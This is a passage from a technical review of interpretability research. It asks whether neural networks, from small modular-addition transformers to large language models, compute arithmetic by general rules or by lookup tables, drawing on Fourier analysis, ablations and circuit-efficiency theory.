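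Wang and colleagues then tested two sets of unseen combinations. The first combined facts from the main group, which amounts to a random split. The second combined facts from the small group, which amounts to a structured split because training never used those facts in combination. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on the first set was at most 9.2%. It became almost perfect on that set after roughly 50 times as many steps, but its accuracy on the second set was still zero after 2 million steps.

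To explain this result, Wang and colleagues replaced one internal activation with its value on a slightly different input and checked whether the prediction changed. They found that the lower layers look up the first fact to produce the middle entity (Michelle), and the upper layers look up the second fact. The upper layers cannot read what the lower layers have stored, so they need their own copy of each fact. Training gives them a copy only of the facts that appeared as the second step in some combination, which excludes the small group. On the second set, the network still found the middle entity correctly, but its upper layers had no copy of the second fact.

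This network combines two lookup tables by a rule. It would be wrong to conclude from its near-perfect score on the first set that it learned to combine any facts it knows, or from its zero on the second that it memorised the combinations.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, the network compared two entities, for example by age. It could look up both facts in the same layers, so it needed only one copy of each, and it passed both kinds of split. In the other, Wang and colleagues returned to the first task and made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, so that both halves could use the same facts. With the data and split unchanged, the network began to generalise to the small group too, though much more slowly than to the main one.

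They also found that the speed of generalisation depended on the ratio of combined to single facts, not on the total amount of data, and they offer this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. In their setup, however, each fact in the main group can be followed by about 19 others from that group, so a ratio of 19 would mean training on every combination. Their ratio of 7.2 means training on about 38% of the combinations, and their highest, 18, means training on about 95%. Enlarging the dataset at a fixed ratio kept this percentage constant, so the result also fits the explanation that speed depends on the share of possible inputs used in training.

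*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examines transformers with shared weights on similar tasks and reports that a network can grok without using the general two-step mechanism, and can acquire that mechanism without grokking. On familiar kinds of input, the networks followed the same path before grokking as after. A late rise in accuracy on a random split is therefore weak evidence that a network has built a general method for combining facts, and the absence of a late rise does not rule out such a method.

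## How the range of tested inputs changes the verdict in language models

Large language models learn arithmetic from text, and nobody has a list of the sums in that text. It probably contains most or all of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, so a correct answer to 47 + 35 does not show whether the model memorized the sum or computed it. A table of the 10,000 answers would take about 76,000 bits, and a model with 6 billion weights could store more than 280,000 times as much at the rate that Morris and colleagues measured.

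Researchers therefore have to look inside the model, but what they find can depend on which sums they test. Two studies of overlapping sets of models reached conflicting conclusions about how the models add.

### A bag of heuristics or a helix

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested prompts such as "226 - 68 =", covering all four basic operations with both numbers between 0 and 300. To find the neurons that mattered, they replaced one neuron's activation with its value on a different prompt and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the second half of the network were enough to reproduce most of its performance.

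Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activation against the two numbers. One neuron was most active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers left a remainder of 2 on division by 5, when the middle digit of the answer was 5, or when the two numbers were equal. The researchers sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron slightly raises the scores of some answers and the correct answer gets the highest total. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts that type applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. They concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm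 nor memorised answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, mainly studied addition of numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that a model represents each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, for instance, 3, 13 and 23 are at the same point.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced its activation for the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number. If it does, this should raise the model's score for the answer to the sum with that different number. The score rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation and 6.13 when they inserted a standard statistical summary with the same nine dimensions. A helix for the total also appeared in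 layers 14 to 18, and later layers converted it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add by rotating around circles, as the modular-addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues does, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two rotations.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Operations | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | Addition, with shorter tests of other tasks |
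| Model studied most closely | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J |
| Prompt | The calculation alone | An instruction or introduction, then the sum |
| GPT-J's accuracy on addition | 23% | 80.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on addition | 30% | 77.2% |
| Llama 8B's accuracy on addition | 97% (version 3) | 98.0% (version 3.1) |
| Main test | Remove groups of neurons | Replace activations with the helix's predictions |

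### How much the range and the test explain

For GPT-J, the range matters a lot. Two-digit sums make up about 11% of the sums in the wider range. If GPT-J answered them equally well in both studies, it must have got about 16% of the larger ones right. This estimate is rough because the prompts differed, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that including instructions improved accuracy significantly. They also found that the main direction in which GPT-J's representations of numbers vary has a sharp break at 100, and took this as a reason to keep to two-digit sums. Their helix therefore describes the range in which GPT-J adds well, and may not extend to three-digit numbers. Shintani's small network, trained only on two-digit sums, also failed on three-digit ones.

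The range of tested inputs explains much less for Llama, which was about equally accurate in both studies. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix for the total fitted Llama 3.1 less well than GPT-J, and they thought Llama probably uses a modified method. Since each team concentrated on a different model, some of the disagreement may come from a difference between the models.

The range also limits what a single neuron's activation can reveal. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly when the first number is near 50. It could be detecting numbers around 50, or its activation could follow a wave of period 100. These look alike on inputs from 0 to 99, but on inputs from 0 to 300, only the wave would peak again at 150 and 250.

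Testing a wider range of inputs did not settle the question, because Nikankin and colleagues looked only for neuron types they had defined in advance. They classified a neuron by taking the prompts on which it contributed most and checking whether at least 60% of them fitted a type. A neuron that follows a wave of period 5 would probably be classified as a detector for one remainder after division by 5, because the prompts on which it contributes most share that remainder. Removing the neuron would also hurt performance most on those prompts, so the removal experiment could give the same result whether the neuron follows a wave or detects a remainder.

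The helix experiment is good evidence that the model reads numbers from a few periodic waves, but a collection of heuristics could use the same waves. GPT-J's mistakes don't distinguish an algorithm from heuristics either. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. A lookup table with random gaps would not produce this pattern, but we should expect it from any method that finds the last digit separately from the approximate size.

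I think the two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. Both describe many neurons that respond to properties such as the remainder on division by 5 or 10. They differ on whether these neurons carry out one calculation together or only add up independent hints. If we could change an intermediate total and the answers changed to match, that would be evidence for a single calculation.

### Months, weekdays and hours

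Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a total in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions like "What month is six months after August?", with offsets of up to two years. There are only 288 such questions about months, so the model could easily have memorised the answers. It also represents the months as points on a circle, which suggests it might answer by moving around that circle.

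Instead, the model adds the numbers in the ordinary way, 6 + 8 = 14, and later converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues established this by copying part of the model's activations from one prompt into another:

- When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".
- When they copied from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted total in more than 60% of cases, if we also count answers that were exactly 100 too high.
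- Some questions, such as "twenty months after October", got the wrong month. When they copied the activations from these into a sum, the model still gave the correct total, here 30, in 63% of cases.

A table that mapped each question directly to a month would not need to contain the number 14. It also would not need to distinguish totals of 9 and 21, since both mean September, but the model does distinguish them.

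Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Different groups of these neurons compute the total for waves of different periods, such as 2, 5 or 10. The model uses the same neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. One of these neurons might look like a heuristic for a remainder when examined alone, but together they produce a quantity that the rest of the model uses. This favours the view that the model carries out one calculation, at least for small totals. Feucht and colleagues also changed the answers by adjusting the waves directly, but they had to amplify the waves tenfold, so later layers may also use other information. Their plain sums involved numbers up to 100, so the experiments provide little evidence about the three-digit sums that Nikankin and colleagues included.

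### A digit table inside a longer procedure

In a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic described how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's activations into *features*, components that each respond to a recognisable pattern, and traced how these influence each other. One path estimates the size of the answer. Another works out the last digit. It uses a feature that activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feature favours answers ending in 5. Later features combine the two paths to give 95.

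The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a table of single-digit sums, which has only 100 entries, or 55 if the order doesn't matter. The model uses it for every sum with those last digits, including 16 + 29 and 76 + 89. The feature was also active in text without any explicit addition, for example where the model had to predict a journal volume's year from its number. As in column addition, using the table is one step in a procedure that can handle many more sums than the table contains. So finding a lookup table in a model is not evidence that the model looks up whole answers.

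Such traces are incomplete. In another case study in the same article, the researchers had to change features by much more than their normal activations to get interesting effects, and inferred that they had found only part of the mechanism. But *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports a similar split, in which some layers mostly approximate the size of the answer with slow waves, while others use fast waves to compute properties such as whether the answer is even.

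### Tasks with too many inputs to memorise

Researchers who train their own networks can avoid the problem of small sums by choosing a task with far more possible inputs, most simply by using larger numbers. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a network to compute the remainder when a^b is divided by c, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100. That gives about 10¹⁴ possible questions. Training for 2,500 epochs of 300,000 examples covers less than 0.001% of them, so almost every random test question is new. The best training method reached about 80% accuracy.

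This rules out a table of whole questions, but there are fewer distinct cases than questions. Only the remainder of a on division by c affects the answer, and the successive powers of a eventually repeat, so the exponent can have at most c different effects. That leaves at most c² cases for each c, or 338,350 in total. A network that could reduce a and b to these cases could look up the answer. Africa and colleagues saw accuracy for c = 23, 46, 69 and 92 jump together from 20% to 100% within 25 epochs, which suggests that the network uses something in common for all multiples of 23. This could be a general procedure or a shared table of powers modulo 23.

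Another approach is to vary the function. Tianyu He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on functions of the form ax + by modulo p. The coefficients a and b changed between sequences, and the network had to infer them from worked examples. Once the training set included enough different functions, the networks could also compute functions that it had left out. At p = 113, a table of all the combinations of coefficients and inputs, about 163 million, would need about 1.1 billion bits. That is more than a thousand times the highest estimate of what the reference transformer could store. But a network could instead look up ax and by in a multiplication table and their sum in an addition table. Those two tables have 12,769 entries each and together need only about 174,000 bits.

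In *In-Context Algebra*, Eric Todd and colleagues (2025) used symbols that could stand for one element in one sequence and a different element in the next, so a symbol's embedding could not store a fixed value. The networks were nearly perfect and could also handle some algebraic structures that were not in their training data. One of their methods was to copy the answer when the sequence already contained the same question, or the same question with its two inputs swapped. This is also a lookup, but the table is in the prompt instead of the weights. The number of symbols and the length of a sequence are still limited.

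*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) combines addition modulo 59 with variables. For example, the model might have to compute b + 19 given c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42. Assigning four of the 12 variable names already gives about 1.4 × 10¹¹ possible lists of assignments. Exoo and colleagues left about 30% of the 3,481 number pairs out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. They also never let certain variables appear in certain positions in the sum. Their two-layer transformer scored 99.4% on the missing pairs and 99.6% on the unfamiliar positions.

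The network learned to add plain numbers before it learned to handle variables. Its attention heads find the numbers assigned to the variables and pass them to the final block of neurons, which adds them the same way it adds numbers given directly. When Exoo and colleagues ran this addition step by itself on all 3,481 pairs, it was 99.94% accurate.

The step that adds the two numbers therefore still has a small finite domain. If training had included every number pair, correct answers to new assignments would have been evidence that the networks had a general way to look up variables, but they could still have used a table for the addition. The evidence against a table is that the networks generalised to pairs missing from training and that their neurons showed periodic patterns. Exoo and colleagues also found that this generalisation occurred only if training included at least about 25%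 of the 3,481 pairs, so even with variables, the networks still needed to train on a substantial share of the addition grid.

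## Periodic structure in the weights

A network trained on every pair leaves no held-out pairs for testing, but researchers can still examine its weights. In networks that have learned addition modulo p, the weights usually rise and fall at regular intervals as the input number increases. The standard explanation is that these networks add numbers by adding angles, as the hand-built circle network for p = 5 does.

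### Adding numbers as angles

Choose a *frequency* k, a whole number from 1 to 56, and let w be k/113 of a full turn. If we place each number a at the angle wa, the numbers from 0 to 112 run round the circle k times. The method then has three steps:

1. Store the cosine and sine of the angles wa and wb.
2. Add the angles, using two identities:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
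3. Give each candidate answer c the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, meaning c is the right answer. Step 3 is easy to implement because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c and can be stored as weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b.

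For example, 100 + 20 is 120, and subtracting 113 leaves 7. At frequency 14, the number 100 is at 140.2° and 20 is at 172.0°. Their cosines are −0.768 and −0.990, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.139. The identities give a cosine of 0.67 and a sine of −0.74 for the sum, which correspond to an angle of 312.2°. The number 7 is at that angle, so it scores 1.

### Why one wave is not enough

At frequency 14, moving eight numbers along goes almost exactly once round the circle, because 14 × 8 = 112. The answer 15 is therefore next to 7 and scores 0.998. The correct answer, 7, still has the highest score, but softmax would give the two almost the same probability.

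Adding waves of other frequencies separates them, because an answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far away on another. This table gives the scores for 100 + 20 on the five frequencies that the reference transformer uses, counting each equally:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
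| 8 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer has a higher total than the answer 23, so the right answer leads by 2.41 with all five waves, compared with 0.0015 with one. To make the right answer about 22,000 times as probable as its closest rival, a network would have to multiply a single wave by about 6,500, but the sum of the five by only about 4. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it probably favours using several waves.

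### Four lines of evidence in the reference transformer

Nanda and colleagues found the method by applying a *Fourier transform*, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. For a list of 113 numbers, this takes a constant and up to 56 frequencies. Only six frequencies were significant in the reference transformer's embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them, its *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention weights, the hidden units and the logits were also periodic. Across all 12,769 pairs, the logits had only 20 significant wave components.

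The second line of evidence comes from the matrix that converts the 512 hidden units into 113 logits. Such a matrix can have up to 113 independent directions, but Nanda and colleagues rebuilt this one from ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency w, with an error of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. They then measured the hidden units' activity along each of the ten directions. If the network uses the algorithm, this activity should follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and these functions explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. When they replaced all 1.44 million logits with a formula with only one adjustable coefficient per key frequency, the loss fell by about 80%.

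For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula containing waves of just one frequency, and products of two such waves, explained more than 85% of the variance. Units tuned to frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through waves of frequency 14. Replacing all 433 units with their formulas raised the already tiny loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

The attention heads do part of the multiplication in step 2. Each head stores a score for every number in a lookup table with 113 entries, and the difference between the scores of a and b determines how much attention each receives. Plotted against the number, the scores form a wave, and a single frequency explains 92% to 99% of their variance. Multiplying these attention weights by the periodic information that the head copies gives products of waves. Two of the four heads work this way, while the other two seem to amplify the waves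 in the embedding.

The fourth line of evidence is ablation. Removing the ten directions from the hidden units' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 of pure guessing. Removing everything else from that output halved the loss. In a separate test on the logits, Nanda and colleagues deleted all but 40 of the 12,769 wave components, and the loss fell by 70%. The network therefore depends on the waves to answer correctly and does slightly better without the rest. Ablations like these, repeated throughout training, give the measures called restricted and excluded loss.

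The same analysis worked on four other random seeds. Each of these networks used three or four key frequencies, and one used 2, 9, 19 and 31. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks on up to 90% of the pairs. Those that saw 60% or more generalised immediately, without grokking, but still used the waves. At 90%, four frequencies explained 98.6% of the variance in the logits, but at 80%, two frequencies explained only 63.9%.

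### Weights from a formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed that a network can add in this way without any training. The network has one hidden layer, and researchers often call it a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights. Its hidden units square their input instead of applying ReLU. Each unit has one frequency, with w as before, and three *phases*, which shift its waves sideways:

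- its input weight for a is cos(wa + φ₁)
- its input weight for b is cos(wb + φ₂)
- its output weight for c is cos(wc + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂.

Writing A for wa + φ₁ and B for wb + φ₂, the unit computes

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The term cos(A + B) contains the sum a + b. Multiplying it by the output weights produces, among others, the wave cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃). Because φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases cancel and leave the score from step 3. Every other wave keeps a phase that differs from unit to unit. With random phases and enough units, these waves roughly cancel out, while the scores for the right answer add up.

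At p = 113, such a unit has 339 weights, but its frequency and two of its phases determine them all. The formula contains no list of answers. Gromov then trained the same kind of network and found that its weights came close to the formula. They were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent.

### Measuring how periodic a unit is

The *inverse participation ratio* (IPR) measures how few frequencies a unit's weights use. It is the sum of the fourth powers of the weight vector's Fourier coefficients, divided by the square of the sum of their squares. A single nonzero coefficient gives 1, two equal coefficients give 0.5, and 113 equal coefficients give 1/113, or about 0.009.

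Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, used this ratio to find where a network stores exceptions to a rule. They averaged it over each unit's three weight vectors, for a, b and the answer. They trained networks like Gromov's on half of the addition grid after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. No rule for addition can produce those wrong answers, so a network that reproduces them must have stored them.

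Without regularisation, the networks learned nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and also got nearly all the held-out pairs right. Power and colleagues had seen the same combination in transformers, but Doshi and colleagues also showed which units were responsible for each behaviour. The units fell into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group. When the researchers removed units starting with the lowest IPR, the network stopped giving the wrong answers but stayed accurate on held-out pairs and uncorrupted training pairs. When they started with the highest IPR, held-out accuracy fell, while the network kept giving the wrong answers it had stored.

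This test is useful because the researchers knew in advance that the network had stored something. Periodic units encoded the rule and non-periodic units encoded the exceptions, as the wave explanation predicts.

Adding weight decay almost eliminated the low-IPR units. Held-out accuracy reached 100%, but training accuracy settled near 65% because the network gave correct answers to the pairs with wrong training labels. Weight decay penalised large weights strongly enough that the network no longer stored these wrong labels, even though this raised the loss on the training set.

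### When the rule and the exceptions share units

The separation is less clean in ReLU networks. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks with one ReLU hidden layer on half of the pairs for p = 113 and corrupted up to 80% of the training answers. With 80% corrupted, the networks answered held-out pairs poorly, and anyone looking only at those answers would have concluded that the networks had not learned addition.

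Liu and Lu then filtered every unit by finding the strongest frequency in its output weights and deleting all other frequencies from its input and output weights. The filtered network was almost perfect on held-out pairs. A second network, built from the deleted parts, still reproduced most of the corrupted answers but did poorly on held-out pairs.

The rule must have come from training rather than from the filter, because it depends on the phases, which the filter does not change. In the trained networks, the phases approximately satisfied φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. If they were unrelated, the waves from different units would cancel instead of pointing to the right answer. A strongest frequency alone would not be evidence of the rule, since even a random list of weights has one.

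When Liu and Lu instead divided the network into whole units, using a method that requires no knowledge of the task, held-out accuracy improved much less. The same unit can therefore contain both part of the rule and some of the stored exceptions. This makes it harder to judge how table-like a network is, because counting periodic units would miss a rule spread across units that also contain many other frequencies.

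### Why training produces waves

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on all 529 input pairs for addition modulo 23. The network had 512 hidden units, almost one for every pair, but each unit learned a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 available frequencies. The phases of units with the same frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle.

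They also proved what a network with such evenly spread units computes if its units square their input. For 3 + 9 at p = 23, the right answer, 12, scores 10.5 on a suitable scale. Two wrong answers, 6 and 18, score 4.75 because they are twice 3 and twice 9, and all the others score −1. Each unit gives a noisy estimate of the answer. Adding the estimates removes most of the noise but leaves the two smaller peaks, because a unit's signal shrinks for some values of the difference a − b between the inputs. This weakness also matters in the dispute over whether such networks use a "Clock" or a "Pizza" algorithm.

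After training, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x², x⁴ or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, which is chance, with x or x³. Squaring a sum produces a product of its two parts, while passing the sum on unchanged does not, so this is what we should expect if the units multiply waves. But the result is not evidence against a lookup table, because the hand-built table network for p = 5 responds similarly. With x², its right answer scores 5 and the others score 3, while with x all five answers tie.

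The frequency a unit ends up with depends on its random starting weights. He and colleagues found that every frequency in a unit grows at first, and that the frequency that comes to dominate usually starts out relatively strong, with its input and output phases nearly aligned. Its lead then grows rapidly.

This analysis assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead derived the waves from the training data in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. Adding a fixed a shifts every b by the same number of places, wrapping round at p. The waves are the patterns for which every such shift changes only the phase. The training equations therefore split into separate equations for each frequency when the weights are small and training covers the whole grid. To check this, they trained a network with 50 hidden units on the full grid for p = 7. About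 half of the units developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted it for 93% of those units.

The same theory explains why Liu and Lu's networks learned the corrupted answers faster than the correct ones at the start of training. In the addition grid, two pairs that share a number in the same position never share an answer. When answers are random, two such pairs sometimes share an answer, and those that do reinforce each other early in training.

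### What waves imply when no pairs are held out

A lookup table only requires the 113 numbers to have different embeddings, so almost any set of distinct embeddings would work. It doesn't use the order of the numbers, and storing answers separately would not lead the embedding to trace five waves. This evidence is available even when training covers every pair, because the network computes the embedding of a before a interacts with b. Researchers can find the waves in the embedding weights without running the network.

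In the hand-built table network, each input weight vector of a hidden unit has a single nonzero entry. Its Fourier transform contains every frequency in similar amounts, so its IPR is only about 0.01 at p = 113. The low-IPR units that Doshi and colleagues found also used many frequencies. A table spread over shared units need not have this pattern, but we would not expect its units to be periodic.

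Periodic embeddings alone do not show that a network has learned an algorithm rather than a lookup table, because the later layers could still use the waves to identify a and b and then look up the answer for that pair.

Any list of 113 numbers, including the random weights a network starts with, can be written exactly as a sum of waves. Any function on the 113 × 113 grid, including a grid of random answers, can likewise be written as a sum of 12,769 wave components. Being able to describe a network in Fourier terms therefore does not by itself show how it works.

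Even finding waves in a + b in the logits is weak evidence that a network uses the algorithm. If a lookup table gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0, its scores equal a constant plus equal amounts of cos(w(a + b − c)) at all 56 frequencies. They contain the waves the algorithm would produce simply because the answers are correct.

Correct answers do not imply that only a few frequencies matter. In a random grid, any 40 of the 12,769 components would on average account for about 0.3% of the variation. In the reference transformer, 40 components were enough to produce the right answers with a lower loss than the complete set. If we removed the five key frequencies from the table's scores, the right answer would still score 0.91 and no other answer would score more than 0.09. Removing them from the reference transformer's scores makes it perform worse than guessing.

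Failing to find sparse waves is only weak evidence for a lookup table, because the waves depend on the order in which we list the numbers, and a different operation can require a different order. Gromov's formula also works for a² + b², but its input weights are then waves in a² instead of a. Wang and colleagues studied XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, on the numbers 0 to 63. They predicted patterns of plus and minus ones instead of smooth waves, and the trained weights matched this prediction. A Fourier transform of those weights in the usual order could look disorganised even though the network uses a compact rule.

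Training can also spread a rule over more frequencies. In some networks, Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with *dropout*, which switches off random hidden units at each training step. With 20% of the units switched off, the networks reached about 99.6% accuracy on held-out pairs, so they had learned more than a table of their training answers. But their embeddings were not sparse, and their eight or nine main frequencies explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits.

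## Training on every input

When training covers every pair, accuracy does not favour the wave algorithm over a table. But the two may need weights of different sizes, and weight decay penalises large weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to explain grokking, and its theory also applies when no pairs are held out.

### Circuit efficiency

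In this theory, a *circuit* is any mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into logits. It is *efficient* if it produces large logits with a small weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. After a network has learned all its training pairs, it can still lower the loss by making its logits larger. That usually takes larger weights, which weight decay pushes back down. If one circuit stores the training pairs and another computes a rule, the more efficient one produces larger logits for the same weight norm, so training gradually shifts weight to it. Grokking follows if the rule works on held-out pairs and is more efficient than storage but slower to form.

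Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation where both circuits were fixed lookup tables and training adjusted only their strength. One table gave the correct answer for every pair, and the other only for the training pairs. When the first table needed half the weight norm of the second but grew more slowly at first, the simulated network grokked. When it needed twice as much, the held-out loss never fell. When both tables grew equally fast, the held-out loss fell without a delay.

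Weight decay therefore favours circuits that need less weight, however they work inside. It favours an algorithm over a lookup table only if the algorithm needs less weight than the table. When we add a pair to the training set, a network that already answers it correctly can stay as it is, but one that gets it wrong needs extra weight to store the answer. The weight needed for a table should therefore increase with the size of the training set, while the weight needed for the rule stays the same. The *critical dataset size* is the size at which the two amounts are equal. Neither amount depends on how strong the weight decay is, so the critical size should not depend on it either.

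### Measuring the cost of storage

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on the standard transformer at p = 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which no rule can predict, to isolate storage. They trained others on large shares of the addition grid to isolate the rule, and kept those in which waves in a + b made up more than 95% of the logits' norm. They varied the seed, the weight decay and the number of training pairs. As the training set grew, the storing networks needed a larger weight norm to reach a given logit, while the norm needed by the rule networks stayed the same.

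The 95% check is weak near full coverage because it counts waves of all 56 frequencies, so a perfect table would also pass. The constant cost is better evidence that the networks used a rule, since a table's cost should have risen.

Weight norms varied considerably between seeds, and some storing networks were more efficient than some rule networks, so a single network's weight norm would be an unreliable guide to its method. Random answers also overstate the weight norm needed to store the complete addition grid, because a + b = b + a lets a table store one answer for both orders. At p = 113, the table would still need 6,441 answers, about three times the 2,050 in the largest training set of the semi-grokking experiment below, which Varma and colleagues chose to lie above the critical size. The theory therefore clearly favours the rule at this p when the network trains on every input.

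### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the critical size exists, a network should abandon a rule when we remove enough of its training data. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on the complete grid and then continuing on a subset, a test that resembles the evidence from loss that Evans proposed. When the subset was smaller than a sharp threshold, the networks still answered the remaining training pairs correctly but got nearly all the dropped pairs wrong. They call this *ungrokking*. The threshold was the same at every weight decay they tried. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks, including modular operations and compositions of permutations, and for most of them the threshold did not depend on weight decay.

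These networks had learned a working rule, then replaced it with a few hundred stored answers that covered fewer pairs, because storing those answers took less weight. Networks usually forget when they learn new material, but here the experimenters only removed examples.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, which could give a network intermediate accuracy on held-out pairs. Varma and colleagues looked for this *semi-grokking* by training ten seeds at each of 20 sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the grid. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in this state, and many others passed through it. One run with 1,532 pairs reached about 55% accuracy on held-out pairs after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then rose to 100%. A table that also used a + b = b + a would have scored about 12%, so during the plateau the network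 was using more than memorized pairs and this symmetry. Varma and colleagues suspect that training produced a series of increasingly efficient circuits for the rule.

The critical size also depends on a network's earlier training. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs ended with about 70% accuracy on the remaining pairs. Networks first trained on the whole grid reached the same accuracy when they were then trained on only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". They also acknowledge that weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because some networks grok without it. They suspect gradient descent itself similarly favors efficient circuits.

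### The largest margin on the complete table

Researchers can define efficiency precisely enough to prove results about it. A network's *margin* on one input is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong score, and its margin on a dataset is its smallest margin on any input in that dataset. Larger weights give a larger margin, so researchers compare networks with the same weight norm.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved what the network with the largest margin on the complete addition table looks like. Like Gromov's, it has one hidden layer whose units square their input. If it has at least 4(p − 1) units, or 448 at p = 113, two things hold:

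- The weights of each unit that isn't switched off are cosine waves of one frequency, with phases that satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ as in Gromov's formula.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs in at least one unit.

Each unit has two input weight vectors and one output weight vector. The unit's contribution to the margin, averaged over all pairs, is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies three Fourier coefficients, one from each vector. Splitting a unit's weight equally between two frequencies reduces every coefficient to 71% of its size and every product of three to 35%. The two products then add up to only 71% of what a single frequency gives, so the units that contribute most to the margin use just one.

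To connect this to training, Morwani and colleagues used a proof by Colin Wei and others that the network with the lowest total loss approaches the largest possible margin as the penalty on weights approaches zero. They trained networks with 500 units at p = 71. With squared units, the margin approached the predicted maximum, and nearly every unit used a single frequency. With ReLU units and an ordinary weight penalty, about 90% of a typical unit's power was in one frequency.

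The theorem describes the best network, which training may not find. It also uses an unusual weight norm, which adds up the cubes of the units' sizes instead of their squares. This may help explain why the theorem requires all 56 frequencies at p = 113, while the reference transformer uses only five. Morwani and colleagues also built a table network with 2p² units that can reproduce any grid of answers. They argue that training doesn't reach such networks because their margins are lower. The proof doesn't establish this, since training could stop before it reaches the optimum.

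Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the result to sums of k numbers modulo p, for which 2^(2k−2) × (p − 1) units are enough. For four numbers modulo 47, that is 2,944 units. They trained a network of this size on half of the 4,879,681 possible inputs and again found units with a single frequency.

When a task has more inputs, the size of the network also becomes evidence against a table. Li and colleagues' network has about 692,000 weights, so storing every answer separately would take about 39 bits per weight, over ten times what Morris and colleagues found transformers can store. But the order of the four numbers doesn't matter, and a table that ignored their order would need only 230,300 answers, or about 1.8 bits per weight, which might fit.

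### Very small tables

Varma and colleagues argue that a large enough training set favours the rule, but they note that when a task has few possible inputs, "even the maximal D may not be 'sufficiently large'", where D is the number of training examples. Addition modulo 5, for example, has only 25 input pairs. If storing 25 answers takes smaller weights than computing them, weight decay will favour a lookup table even when the network trains on every pair.

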